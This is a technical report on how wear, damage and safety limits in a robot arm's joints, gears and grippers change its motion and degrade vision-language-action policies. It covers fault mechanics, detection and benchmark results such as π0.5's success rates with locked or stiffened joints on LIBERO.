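# How faults in a robot's body affect robot foundation models, compared with changes in what they see and are told

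## What is an embodiment-side fault, and how does it differ from a change in what the robot sees or is told?

Robot foundation models are large neural networks trained on recordings of many tasks, and often of many robots, to control a robot directly from its sensor readings. The dominant design for robot arms is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's own state, and outputs actions. Roboticists call a network that chooses actions this way a policy.

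An embodiment-side fault is a change in the robot's body or control hardware that alters how a command becomes motion, such as a locked joint, a stiffened gearbox, a drifting calibration or a weakened motor. Developers train robot foundation models on robots in working order, and most research on the robustness of VLA models has dealt with perceptual and semantic shifts. In a perceptual shift, the images or other sensor readings change, for example because someone bumps a camera or moves a lamp. In a semantic shift, the instruction, the objects or the goal changes. Any of these changes can make a task fail, but they enter the control loop at different places, which determines what evidence of the change reaches the policy.

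### One pass through the control loop

A VLA model learns by imitation. Human operators steer a robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the network to make the operators' actions likely, given what the sensors recorded at that moment. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), which describes a VLA model of the same name, gives the objective as maximising the average of log π(a | o, ℓ), where o is the observation, ℓ the instruction and a a short sequence of actions. The observation contains one or more camera images and the robot's proprioception, its measurements of its own joint positions or hand pose. The objective does not score the motion that follows an action. The body affects training only through the recordings, which come from a healthy robot.

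OpenVLA-OFT, one such network, is used repeatedly in the fault experiments. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) describes how it turns each camera image into 256 vectors and the robot's state into one more, then places them in a sequence with the words of the instruction. One pass through the network produces an action chunk, a short series of actions that the robot executes before the network runs again. For a single arm, the chunk holds eight actions, each made up of seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper.

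A conventional controller below the policy turns each action into motor torques. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, note that manipulation policies rarely output torques directly, because learning at that level takes too much data. They output either joint angles or a pose for the hand. If the output is a hand pose, an extra calculation called inverse kinematics finds joint angles that put the hand in that pose. The motors then turn the joints, the links move, the gripper closes, and the cameras record a new image. The action-to-motion map consists of everything between the policy's command and the arm's actual movement: the controller, motors, joints, links and gripper.

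The controller runs faster than the policy. In *LIBERO-RIG*, a benchmark of hardware changes by Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), the simulated arm executes one action every 50 milliseconds, but OpenVLA-OFT computes a new chunk of actions only after eight actions, or 400 milliseconds. π0.5, in its usual configuration, computes a new chunk after five actions. Between chunks, the controller reads the joint positions at every step, but the policy receives no new image. If the arm moves wrongly early in a chunk, the remaining actions are still based on the old image.

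The amount of harm this causes depends partly on the form of the action. An absolute action tells the robot to reach a given pose, while a delta action tells it to move by a given amount from its present pose. In more than 13,000 trials on real robots, Feng and colleagues found that delta actions consistently did better when well implemented. Eight of the nine models in LIBERO-RIG use them. Feng and colleagues also point out that, with delta actions, tracking errors can build up into drift.

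Suppose, for example, that a weak motor lets the hand cover only 80 percent of the distance in any command, and a chunk contains eight movements of 2 cm in the same direction. If each delta starts from the hand's measured position, the hand loses 0.4 cm per step and ends the chunk 3.2 cm short. With absolute targets spaced 2 cm apart, each new command includes the distance left over from the last one, so the shortfall settles at 0.5 cm. The policy can use new images to correct either error, but only at the next chunk.

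Some systems measure each delta in a chunk from the pose predicted for the previous step, while others measure it from the pose at the start of the chunk. Feng and colleagues prove that the network's prediction errors can grow in proportion to the chunk's length with the first method but stay bounded with the second. In LIBERO-RIG, each delta is measured from the arm's measured pose at that control step, so a movement that falls short shifts the starting point of every movement after it.

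### LIBERO and its success rate

Much of the evidence on faults comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of table-top tasks for a seven-joint Franka Panda arm. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark to study how robots learn one task after another. It has 130 tasks, with 50 human demonstrations for each. VLA researchers usually use four of its suites, each with ten tasks. LIBERO-Spatial varies where objects are placed, LIBERO-Object varies which object the arm must fetch, LIBERO-Goal varies what the arm must do with a fixed set of objects, and LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, has longer tasks.

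Each task has a goal in the form of logical conditions, such as On(bowl, plate). The simulator counts an episode as a success if all the conditions are met before time runs out. The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed, so a clumsy placement counts as much as a clean one. On healthy arms, success rates are near 100 percent. Kim and colleagues' training recipe raised OpenVLA's average over the four suites from 76.5 to 97.1 percent.

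### Three lines of notation

The loop fits in three lines:

o = h(s)

a = policy(o, instruction)

s′ = f(s, a)

Here s is the physical state: the arm's joint angles and velocities, the gripper, and the position of every object. The function h represents the cameras and other sensors, which turn s into an observation. The function f gives the next state, s′, when the policy issues action a in state s. An embodiment-side fault changes f, whereas a perceptual shift changes h, and a semantic shift changes the instruction or the goal, or the objects they refer to.

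An embodiment-side fault is a change in the robot's part of f, the action-to-motion map. The function f also includes the physics of the objects, so a heavier bowl or a slippery plate changes f even when the robot has no fault.

Liu and colleagues define each task in the benchmark by a distribution of starting states and a goal. They assume that f, which they call the transition function, is the same for every task. All 130 tasks therefore run on one body, and a score of 97 percent measures performance only under that f.

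### A bowl, a plate and six changes

In every LIBERO-Spatial task, the arm has to put a bowl on a plate. The table holds two identical bowls, so the instruction identifies the right one by its position, for example as the black bowl between the plate and a ramekin. The table below applies six changes to that task. The first four follow the kinds of variation in *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a robustness benchmark that alters cameras, lighting, wording and layout, among other things. The locked joint comes from *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (Jo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), and the rotated commands come from Cui and colleagues.

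| Change | Where it acts | The policy's first input |
|---|---|---|
| The scene camera twists 10 degrees on its mount | h | The image differs |
| The light changes colour and direction | h | The image differs |
| The instruction has the same meaning in other words | Instruction | The text differs |
| The other bowl becomes the target | Instruction and goal | The text differs |
| One joint locks at its present angle | f | Nothing differs |
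| Every command executes in a frame rotated 10 degrees about the vertical | f | Nothing differs |

The last two rows explain why a policy's first output can be identical with a healthy and a damaged arm. At the start of the episode, both arms hold the same pose in front of the same bowls, so the camera images, the joint angles reported by the encoders, and the instruction are all the same. Given the same inputs, the same network produces the same chunk. (A model that samples its actions randomly, as π0.5 does, also needs the same random seed.) Cui and colleagues checked the images for the rotated frame and found the first one pixel-identical to the healthy run's; later images differ only because the arm has moved differently. With a rotation of 10 degrees, a command to move 5 cm towards the bowl leaves the hand nearly 9 mm to one side.

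Cui and colleagues call a fault of this type latent, meaning that it doesn't change the camera images for a given pose of the arm and objects. It shows only in the robot's motion or reported state. A bent finger would not be latent, because the camera would record it at once.

Even after the arm has strayed from its path, the policy has little evidence of a fault. In the form Black and colleagues give, the policy conditions on only the current observation and keeps no record of its earlier commands. An image of a hand 9 mm to the left of its intended path is therefore the same whether a fault moved it there or the episode began that way. The policy can correct from the hand's current position, but its next command passes through the same altered f. Jo and colleagues show one policy completing a LIBERO task on a healthy arm and failing it when a single joint locks. They attribute such failures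 partly to this cycle, in which each faulty motion produces an observation further from those in the training data.

### Why a fault is not noise on the command

A fault changes the map from the robot's state s and action a to its next state s′. The healthy map f is replaced by a different map f\*, so that s′ = f\*(s, a) for the rest of the episode. Adding random noise to the policy's actions is easy in simulation, but it doesn't reproduce a fault such as a damaged arm, because it gives s′ = f(s, a + ε), where f is still the healthy map and ε is a fresh random error at every step.

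Persistence matters because errors that vary randomly from step to step partly cancel. A constant error of 1 mm per step along one axis, if nothing corrects it, leaves the hand 64 mm off after 64 steps. Independent random errors of the same size leave it about 8 mm off, because their typical sum grows with the square root of the number of steps.

The error from a damaged joint also depends on the arm's pose. For a small movement, the hand's displacement is approximately the sum, over the seven joints, of J<sub>j</sub>(q) Δq<sub>j</sub>, where Δq<sub>j</sub> is the rotation of joint j and J<sub>j</sub>(q) is the hand's displacement per unit of that rotation when the arm is in configuration q. Locking joint j removes its term from the sum. Locking the base joint therefore removes a lot of motion when the arm is stretched out, because a small turn of that joint would move the hand far sideways,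 but almost none when the hand is close to the joint's axis. Unlike random noise, a locked joint also makes some poses unreachable.

Jo and colleagues offer some evidence that the difference appears in practice. They recorded how the robot's state changed from step to step under action noise and under locked joints, and projected the records onto a two-dimensional map, where the two groups separate. Such maps distort distances, so the result supports a difference in pattern but does not measure its size. The argument from f gives stronger support than the map does for their conclusion that robustness to disturbed commands need not carry over to a disturbed body.

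The distinction is less sharp for some faults than for others. Cui and colleagues simulate miscalibration by multiplying every command by a fixed rotation, and weak or overstrong actuation by multiplying it by a fixed factor. Like noise, both faults change the command in a way that doesn't depend on the arm's pose. But each fault applies the same change to every command, so a controller may be able to correct for it. When Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation applied, the replays succeeded about as often as on the healthy arm. No fixed correction to the commands can undo a locked joint, however. The other six joints can sometimes bring the hand to the same place, but only by moving the arm differently.

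### Borderline cases

A broken camera is a hardware fault, but this report counts it as a perceptual shift because it acts through h and the arm still moves as commanded. LIBERO-RIG instead groups camera changes with other hardware changes, because its subject is the whole robot set-up. Four of its eleven kinds of hardware change concern cameras, so its overall averages mix changes to h with changes to f.

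Worn gripper pads are mostly a change in f, because they alter how a grasp holds. They are also faintly visible in close-range images from a wrist camera.

Encoders, the sensors that measure joint angles, are harder to classify because both the policy and the controller use their readings. The policy receives them as proprioception, which belongs to h. The controller uses them to decide how much torque to apply, which belongs to f. Cui and colleagues tested the two paths separately with OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial, running 100 episodes per setting. The success rate was 96 percent with 2 cm of random noise in the position reported to the policy, and 47 percent with the same noise inside the controller. A real encoder error would corrupt both paths at once, and it might be a constant offset rather than the fresh noise these tests drew at each step.

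Not every policy is nearly immune, either. Three of the nine models in LIBERO-RIG (NORA, MolmoAct and LingBot-VA) are immune by construction, because their networks never receive the arm's reported state. But X-VLA, which outputs absolute poses and relies on the reported state to place them, fell from 97.6 to 77.7 percent under the heaviest noise.

An unusual starting pose changes the initial s but leaves h and f the same, since the cameras still work and the arm still moves as commanded. Fei and colleagues call this perturbation "robot initial states", one of the seven kinds they test, and it reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1 to 37.2 percent. Because the arm had no fault, the result measures how well the policy handles unfamiliar arm configurations. This is indirectly relevant to faults, because a locked or dragging joint also moves the arm into unfamiliar configurations. The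 fault then also distorts every movement the policy makes to leave them.

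## How do wear, damage and safety limits change what a robot's body does?

The robot's part of f, the action-to-motion map, comes from mechanics. For an arm with rigid links, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Incipient fault diagnosis for robot manipulators based on evolution of friction characteristics*, give the standard equation of motion:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + G(q) + F(q̇) = τ

The joint angles are q, their speeds q̇ and their accelerations q̈. M(q)q̈ is the torque needed to accelerate the arm's mass, C(q, q̇)q̇ is the torque that moving joints exert on one another, G(q) is the torque needed to hold the arm against gravity, and F(q̇) is the friction in the joints. The controller sets τ, the torque the motors supply, from the difference between the commanded and measured poses, so the arm's acceleration depends on how much of that torque remains after friction and gravity.

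Wear mainly raises F. Damage can alter any of the terms and the geometry that links the joint angles to the hand's position. Safety limits cap the torque, speed or angle that the controller allows, without changing the machinery itself.

### Friction, grease and heat

The simplest model of joint friction has two terms:

friction torque = F<sub>c</sub>·sign(v) + F<sub>v</sub>·v

where v is the joint's speed. The first term, Coulomb friction, has a constant size and always opposes the motion. The second, viscous friction, grows with speed because the moving parts shear the grease between them. On the base joint of a six-joint industrial arm turning at 5 degrees per second, Zhou and colleagues measured a friction torque of about 15 N·m in each direction. Each time that joint reverses, the friction torque therefore swings by 30 N·m, and a hand that makes small corrections above an object reverses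 often.

A real joint also needs more torque to start moving than to keep moving. For positive speeds, Zhou and colleagues use a fuller model:

F = F<sub>c</sub> + (F<sub>s</sub> − F<sub>c</sub>)·exp(−|v/V<sub>s</sub>|<sup>α</sup>) + F<sub>v</sub>·v<sup>β</sup>

F<sub>s</sub> is the friction at standstill, V<sub>s</sub> sets how quickly the extra friction fades as the joint speeds up, and α and β adjust the shape of the curve. F<sub>c</sub>, F<sub>s</sub>, V<sub>s</sub> and α describe how the microscopic high points of the metal surfaces rub against each other, so they change as the joint wears. F<sub>v</sub> and β describe the lubricant. Losing lubricant should also change the surface terms, because a thinner film lets the metal touch more.

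How far extra friction displaces the hand depends on the controller. Suppose a controller already compensates for a healthy joint's friction and adds 500 N·m of torque per radian of position error. An extra 5 N·m of friction then stops the joint up to 0.01 radian short of its target, which is 6 mm at a hand 60 cm from the axis. If each delta action starts from the measured pose, repeated commands to move 5 mm may produce no movement. With absolute targets, the error grows with each new target until the joint breaks free. A controller with an integral term can also free the joint because it keeps adding torque while an error persists, but the policy may have issued several more commands by then.

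Friction also changes in a healthy arm as it warms up. Grease is pasty at room temperature and thins as it warms. *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots* (Bauer, Neher and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a temperature difference of 50 K changes the friction parameters by 40 to 60 percent. Factory arms go through much of this range in ordinary use. *Automated Condition Monitoring for Industrial Robot Gears* (Nentwich, 2023) shows a gearbox in a car-body plant whose temperature varied by about 30 K over two months. Zhou and colleagues ran their arm for more than 24 hours to be sure it had reached a steady temperature. At speeds above 3 degrees per second, friction in one joint fell as the arm ran, with a large part of the drop in the first hour.

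Heat also expands the arm and changes how precisely its gears transmit motion. Bauer and colleagues cite an error of 0.441 mm at the tool of one industrial arm, which is too small to make it miss a bowl in tasks like those in LIBERO. The change in friction is more likely to affect such tasks, particularly if the arm's controller follows its targets loosely.

Wear in a robot's joints is hard to measure. *Modeling and Experiment Design for Identification of Wear in a Robot Joint* (Bittencourt and Axelsson, 2014) analysed friction data from accelerated wear tests and found that uncertainties in temperature and load affected friction more than wear did. Zhou and colleagues report, from earlier experiments, that wear first shows at low speeds, while temperature effects mask it at high speeds. A joint turning at 3 degrees per second moves a hand 60 cm away at about 31 mm/s. Robots often approach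 objects at this speed or slower, so early wear would add friction mainly to the fine movements just before a grasp.

Accelerated tests run a robot under heavy load, sometimes for months or years, until it fails. They show how wear changes friction, but not how soon that would happen in ordinary use. Simulated faults are hard to compare with measured ones. Jo and colleagues apply friction scales of 150, 200 and 300 to simulated joints. These can't be compared directly with a measured change of 40 to 60 percent, because the resulting friction depends on the torque being multiplied, and a simulated joint may start with almost no friction.

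### How gears and grippers wear

Nentwich's dissertation covers the large gearboxes in robot arms that lift more than 200 kg. Overloading, unsuitable lubrication and ageing damage them. In the bearings, repeated stress opens tiny cracks under the metal surface, and the cracks grow until flakes break off. Hard particles in the lubricant scrape or dent the surfaces. Moisture causes rust, and stray electric currents burn small pits. Excessive loads can crack a bearing, and shocks can dent one that is standing still. Gear teeth fail in similar ways.

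Lighter arms have different gears, but they have this problem too. Madsen's *Joint Dynamics and Adaptive Feedforward Control of Lightweight Industrial Robots* reports that wear and temperature changes alter how the joints of collaborative robots behave over time, which affects motion control, force control and safety. These robots work near people and often use strain-wave gears, a compact type with a flexible toothed ring.

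Worn gear teeth also leave a gap between them, called backlash. When the motor reverses, it turns through this gap before the link begins to move. A gap of 0.1 degrees at the base joint lets a hand 70 cm away move about 1.2 mm while the motor stays still. Gravity presses the teeth of a loaded shoulder joint to one side, which can hide the gap as long as the load keeps its direction. Gravity doesn't do this at the base joint, because that joint turns about a vertical axis.

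The controller may not measure this gap directly. According to LINK-SIC's *Past Work*, a summary of robotics research at Linköping University, a standard controller relies only on sensors that measure the angles of the motor shafts. The bearings and gears lie between those sensors and the arm, so the controller can record a perfect motor movement while the arm moves late or not at all.

Backlash is also easy to simulate wrongly. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) presents FailBench, a simulator for studying what household robots hit, drop or spill when they fail. Its loose-joint fault represents backlash and worn parts by reducing the joint's damping and control, which would make the joint wobble but wouldn't by itself reproduce the gap each time the joint reverses direction.

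Wear can weaken a gripper's hold on an object. Two fingers that each press with force N can carry a weight of up to 2μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the pads and the object. With N = 10 N and μ = 0.8, the limit is 16 N, more than three times the 4.9 N weight of a half-kilogram bowl. If worn or greasy pads reduce μ to 0.3, the limit falls to 6 N. The gripper can still hold the bowl, but the bowl slips if the arm accelerates it upwards at more than about 2.2 m/s². A worn gripper can therefore pass a test in which it holds the object still and fail during a fast lift. Weaker finger motors have the same effect because they reduce N.

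### Joints, links and sensors after damage

A locked joint does not move, whatever the controller commands. A seized bearing or a brake that stays closed can cause this. In a free-swinging joint, the motor supplies no torque, so everything beyond the joint moves under gravity and the pull of the rest of the arm. One FailBench simulation switches off a shoulder joint, and the arm drops onto the table. Many arms have brakes that close when the power fails, so the same electrical fault can lock a joint on one arm and leave it swinging freely on another.

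A collision can bend a link without harming any motor or sensor. The controller still calculates the hand's position from the original dimensions, so the hand is in the wrong place even when every joint reaches its commanded angle. A 2-degree bend 40 cm from the hand moves it by about 14 mm. The error changes direction as the link turns, so no single shift of the target corrects it in every pose.

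An encoder that slips in a collision causes a similar error. If the base encoder reads 1 degree too high and the policy uses absolute targets, the joint stops 1 degree short, and a hand 60 cm from the axis ends up about 10 mm to one side. With delta actions, most of this error cancels because the controller measures both the start and the end of the movement with the same wrong encoder. The movement is still rotated by 1 degree, which causes an error of 0.9 mm over 5 cm. The policy also still receives a wrong joint angle in its proprioception, and that angle no longer agrees with the camera image.

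When a motor loses part of its torque, the effect on movement depends on the arm's pose. Suppose that a shoulder motor can supply 80 N·m and needs 40 N·m to hold the arm outstretched. A 30 percent loss leaves 56 N·m. Holding the arm up still requires 40 N·m, so only 16 N·m remain for acceleration and friction, 60 percent less than the 40 N·m available before. With the arm folded, the motor needs much less torque to counter gravity, and the loss may go unnoticed. LIBERO-RIG uses a fixed scaling for weak actuation, which leaves out this dependence on pose.

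### When the limit is deliberate

An arm that obeys its safety limits is working as designed, but the limits still change the f that the policy has to work through. Jo and colleagues therefore list safety-imposed joint limits, along with wear and collision damage, among the causes of joint-level faults.

A cap of 250 mm/s on the hand's speed limits it to 12.5 mm per command at 20 commands a second, the rate in LIBERO-RIG. A 10 mm movement is unchanged, but a 20 mm movement loses 7.5 mm. Over a chunk of eight 20 mm movements, the hand covers 100 mm instead of 160 mm. A motor that delivers 80 percent of each movement shortens all movements by the same proportion, whereas the cap shortens only fast ones, and the fastest most. The cap therefore mostly affects carrying objects across the table. If the gripper is due to close on an object at the end of those eight movements, though, it closes 60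 mm short.

With absolute targets, the hand still falls another 7.5 mm behind with every fast command, but it catches up once the commands slow down because the destination is preserved. With delta actions measured from the actual pose, the missing 60 mm is lost until the policy corrects for it from a new image. A cap also makes movements take longer. Under this one, carrying a bowl 50 cm takes at least two seconds, which counts against LIBERO's time limit.

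A force limit affects an arm only when it is in contact with something. An arm limited to 30 N opens a drawer that needs 20 N as it did before, but stalls at one that needs 40 N. A restricted joint range affects the arm only when a joint reaches the end of that range and can turn no further in that direction. Some tasks may never bring the arm to these limits, so a high success rate under a limit may mean that the arm never reached it.

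Drives commonly reduce the permitted current when a motor gets hot. This derating lowers the available torque, as motor damage would, and its effect depends on the arm's pose in the same way, but it ends when the motor cools. It is more likely late in a long shift or after the arm has held a load while outstretched.

A protective stop halts the whole arm, for example because someone has come too close. If the software keeps issuing 20 commands a second, the arm can miss 20 of them in a one-second stop, and its motion no longer matches the policy's actions. If the software pauses too, the arm resumes with the rest of a chunk of actions that the policy computed before the stop, and by then the person may have moved the bowl.

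### Sudden faults, slow faults and what the robot can detect

FailBench assigns each fault either an instant onset (a stuck joint, a shutdown or a restricted range of motion) or a gradual one (friction, looseness, a weakening grip or sensor drift). Gear wear that develops over months is effectively constant during a half-minute task, so a test can set it before the episode begins. A joint that locks while the arm is carrying a bowl tests the policy differently, because the policy's first images and movements came from a healthy arm.

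The table gives the usual onset of each fault and the evidence available to an arm that measures only motor angle and motor current. The last column follows from the mechanics above. Arms that also have torque sensors or a second encoder behind the gears can detect more.

| Fault | Usual onset | Evidence at the motor |
|---|---|---|
| Worn gears or bearings | Gradual | Higher current, easily confused with cold grease or a heavier load |
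| Backlash | Gradual | Slight: the motor meets less resistance while it crosses the gap |
| Worn gripper pads | Gradual | Almost none until an object slips |
| Locked or free-swinging joint | Sudden | A large gap between the commanded and measured angles |
| Bent link | Sudden | Slight: the torque needed against gravity changes |
| Encoder offset | Sudden after a collision, otherwise gradual | Almost none: the reading still matches the target |
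| Motor derating | Over minutes or hours | The drive imposes it and can report it |
| Speed cap, range limit or protective stop | Sudden | The controller imposes it and can report it |

A report from the controller may not reach the policy, because the VLA models described so far have no input for an error code or a speed limit. The policy can therefore keep issuing commands as if the arm had no speed cap, even when the controller has reported one.

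In the gearboxes that Nentwich studied, the controller raises errors that stop automatic operation when the gears do not transmit torque as expected. He ran four accelerated wear tests. Three lasted 3 months and ended with worn motor pinions, a drastic increase in noise, and a gear blocked by a broken roller bearing. The fourth lasted 12 months and was the only one recorded as ending because controller errors had become more frequent, though errors may also have occurred in the others.

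Extra monitoring can give earlier warning. In two of the tests, both vibration and motor current showed trends or anomalies more than a week before the end. Nentwich's method compares each vibration recording with recordings from the same robot when it was healthy, taken across a range of gearbox temperatures. It requires the robot to repeat the same movement, one joint at a time. One method in Bittencourt's *Modeling and Diagnosis of Friction and Wear in Industrial Robots* (2014) also relies on repetition, comparing data from successive runs of the same operation. Unlike an arm on a production line, an arm controlled by a VLA model rarely makes exactly the same movement twice, so it would need a separate test movement.

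Zhou and colleagues' test takes less than three minutes per joint and needs no new sensors. It measures friction at 15 speeds and checks whether the fitted parameters fall within the range of a healthy arm, both cold and warm. Their evidence that it detects wear is indirect, because they imitated wear by hanging weights on the arm. At the wrist joint they examined, the test detected a 5 kg weight but could not distinguish 2 kg from no weight. Temperature remains a complication because standard industrial arms have no temperature sensor in the gearbox. Bauer and colleagues estimated the grease temperature from a sensor on the housing, with an average error of 1.3 K, but only on a single joint on a test bench.

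Cost also affects how many faults go unnoticed. In Nentwich's cost model, vibration monitoring raised the yearly cost per robot by about 7 percent for robots kept for 7 years and lowered it by about 10 percent for robots kept for 14 years, so owners who replace their robots early have little financial reason to install it.

### How often robots fail

Nentwich concluded from historical data and expert interviews that gear defects in large industrial arms are rare but cause long downtime. A gear fault usually means replacing the whole robot on the line.

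Ground robots in the field had a much worse record. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) examined 44 representative failures from 13 studies of robots for urban search and rescue and military operations. The mean time between failures was 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. If failures occur at a constant rate, such a robot has between a one-in-three and a three-in-four chance of failing during an eight-hour shift. The most common sources of physical failure were the control system and the effectors, the parts a robot uses to move or handle things. In one of the studies, 94 percent of failures stopped the task until someone made a repair. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) drew on 10 studies and 15 robot models. One of those studies followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and another covered the rescue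 work at the World Trade Center.

These figures are over twenty years old and come from vehicles working in rough conditions, so they can't be used to estimate how often a tabletop arm fails. Nentwich's finding concerns machines far larger than the Franka Panda. Neither source includes a failure rate for the small arms and two-finger grippers used in most VLA research. Humanoid robots would need separate records of operating hours and which parts failed.

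Failure counts also leave out much of what affects a policy. A maintenance engineer would not count cold grease, slightly worn pads or a speed cap as a failure, so they would not appear in these records. But an arm can start every morning with cold grease, and a speed cap applies for as long as it is switched on.

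## What happens when a joint locks, loses range or stiffens?

Jo and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO's simulated arm with one faulty joint at a time. For each fault on each joint, they ran every task 50 times, for 500 episodes in each of the four suites and 2,000 in total. Both models executed eight actions before computing a new chunk. On the healthy arm, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 95.8 percent of episodes and π0.5 in 96.6 percent.

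The faults took three forms. A locked joint kept its angle for the whole episode. A range-limited joint could move only within a window of 5 or 3 percent of its normal range, centred on its current angle. A stiffened joint had 150, 200 or 300 times its normal friction loss (the simulator's setting for dry friction), but its motor's torque limit did not change.

The table gives π0.5's success rates in percent. Jo and colleagues number the joints from j0 at the base to j6 at the hand.

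| Joint | 5% range | 3% range | Locked | Friction ×150 | Friction ×200 | Friction ×300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (j0) | 85.5 | 75.5 | 57.4 | 69.4 | 62.1 | 60.5 |
| Shoulder (j1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64.3 | 51.8 | 34.0 |
| Upper arm (j2) | 81.6 | 66.3 | 37.5 | 46.6 | 43.7 | 44.0 |
| Elbow (j3) | 11.8 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Forearm (j4) | 87.0 | 87.0 | 85.2 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Wrist (j5) | 91.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 87.9 | 88.3 | 89.0 |
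| Hand (j6) | 71.4 | 69.0 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| Average | 61.3 | 56.6 | 48.4 | 61.4 | 57.7 | 55.1 |

With 2,000 episodes behind each score, chance accounts for about 2 points either way, so most differences between joints are real. (Another table in the paper gives 6.3 percent for the locked elbow, which doesn't affect any conclusion here.)

Which joint locked mattered much more than which model was used. OpenVLA-OFT averaged 42.3 percent with a locked joint, 6 points below π0.5, and the two models never differed by more than about 10 points on the same joint. π0.5's score ranged from 0 to 87 percent across joints. Its average of 48.4 percent therefore depends heavily on which joints are included, and would be 66.7 percent without the shoulder and elbow. The average also gives every joint equal weight, as if all seven were equally likely to lock.

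Leaving a joint a little movement instead of locking it can raise the success rate considerably, depending on the joint. Franka Emika's datasheet, *Panda* (2019), gives the arm's base joint a range of 332 degrees. With 5 percent of that range, the joint can turn 8.3 degrees each way, which moves a hand 60 cm from the axis through about 17 cm. π0.5 succeeded in 85.5 percent of episodes with that much movement, compared with 57.4 percent when the base was locked. The shoulder's range is 202 degrees, so 5 percent leaves it about 5 degrees each way, and π0.5 still failed every time. The shoulder tips the whole arm forward and back, and Jo and colleagues report that faults there mainly affect vertical motion and often make the task impossible for any controller.

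### Why the joints differ

Jo and colleagues explain part of the pattern with a sensitivity score for each joint, calculated from successful episodes on the healthy arm:

sensitivity of joint j = ū<sub>j</sub> · κ̄<sub>j</sub>

The first factor, ū<sub>j</sub>, is the share of the joint's range that the task uses. For each episode, this is the joint's largest angle minus its smallest, divided by the full range the joint allows. The second factor, κ̄<sub>j</sub>, is the average length of the joint's column in the Jacobian, the matrix that converts small joint rotations into hand movement. For a rotating joint, this length is the distance from the joint's axis to the hand. If the gripper has several measuring points, the score uses the one that moves most. Both factors are averages over episodes.

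If the base joint turns through 40 degrees during a task, about 12 percent of its range, while the hand stays 0.6 m from the joint's axis, the joint's sensitivity is 0.12 × 0.6, or 0.072. A joint that the task barely uses scores low, even if it could move the hand a long way. A joint whose axis runs close to the hand also scores low.

However, dividing by the full range inflates the scores of joints with shorter ranges. The elbow's range is only 172 degrees, roughly half the base joint's. If both joints turn 30 degrees with the hand 0.6 m away, they move it equally far, but the elbow's score is almost twice as high. The score also counts only changes in the hand's position, not its orientation. The last joint spins the gripper in place, so that joint should score close to zero. Yet π0.5 dropped 30 points when it was locked, probably because a gripper at the wrong angle can't close around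 the rim of a bowl.

The score also leaves out direction, which a flat arm with two joints can illustrate. The shoulder is at the origin, and a 0.3 m link runs from it along the x-axis to the elbow. A second 0.3 m link runs from the elbow in the y-direction, so the hand is at (0.3, 0.3). If the shoulder turns by Δq<sub>1</sub> radians and the elbow by Δq<sub>2</sub>, the hand moves by approximately

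(−0.3, 0.3) · Δq<sub>1</sub> + (−0.3, 0) · Δq<sub>2</sub>

The policy commands a movement of 2 cm in the −x direction, or (−0.02, 0). A controller that inverts the Jacobian solves for the shoulder and elbow rotations. Only the shoulder can move the hand in y, so Δq<sub>1</sub> must be zero, and the elbow must make the whole movement by turning 0.067 radians, or 3.8 degrees.

Locking the shoulder has no effect, because the controller wasn't using it. If the elbow is locked and the controller still treats it as free, the hand doesn't move. The next camera image is the same as the last, so a policy with no memory may repeat the same command until time runs out.

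A controller that accounted for the lock would turn the shoulder instead. The best turn, 0.033 radians, would move the hand 1 cm in −x and 1 cm in +y. The hand would still be 1.4 cm from its target, compared with 2 cm if it had not moved.

A command to move 2 cm in +y gives a different error. The controller turns the shoulder by 0.067 radians and the elbow back by the same angle to cancel the sideways motion. With the elbow locked, only the shoulder turns, and the hand moves 2 cm in +y as commanded but also 2 cm in −x. If a bowl is nearby, the hand could knock it over.

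If both joints used the same share of their range, the shoulder would have the higher sensitivity score because it is farther from the hand (0.42 m, compared with 0.3 m for the elbow). For the first command, though, locking the elbow stops the hand, while locking the shoulder has no effect. Because the score is averaged over a whole task, it can't show which joint a single command depends on.

The Panda has more freedom than this flat arm. It has seven joints, so when one locks, six remain, the same number as the components of a hand pose. In most poses those six can still produce any small movement of the hand, though sometimes only with large joint rotations, and the arm's reach shrinks. LIBERO's controller also works with torques instead of angles, so in the simulator the healthy joints would not stay perfectly still as the shoulder did in the first example.

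Compensating for the locked joint at each step did not improve π0.5's performance. Jo and colleagues gave a controller the identity of the locked joint and had it use the other six to bring the hand as close as possible to each commanded pose. π0.5 averaged 46.8 percent with this controller and 48.6 percent without it. Jo and colleagues attribute this to small remaining errors and to changes in the arm's configuration, which gradually take the arm away from the movements in the training data.

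Locking the same joint may affect different arms differently. Jo and colleagues also ran π0.5 on a real Trossen WidowX AI arm, which had to pick up and place a bowl. With joint 4 or joint 5 locked, π0.5 alone failed in every trial, whereas the simulated Panda succeeded about 86 percent of the time with the same-numbered joints locked. The WidowX has only six joints, so it has no extra joint to compensate for a locked one. The task was still possible with a locked joint, because π0.5 succeeded in most of those trials when paired with their correction module, compared with every trial on the healthy arm.

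### Does a stiffened joint still move?

A locked joint puts some hand poses out of reach, so a failed episode may reflect the arm's limits rather than the policy's. Jo and colleagues argue that friction removes no poses, so the drop in success under friction shows a mismatch between commanded and actual motion. Their argument holds only if the motor can overcome the friction.

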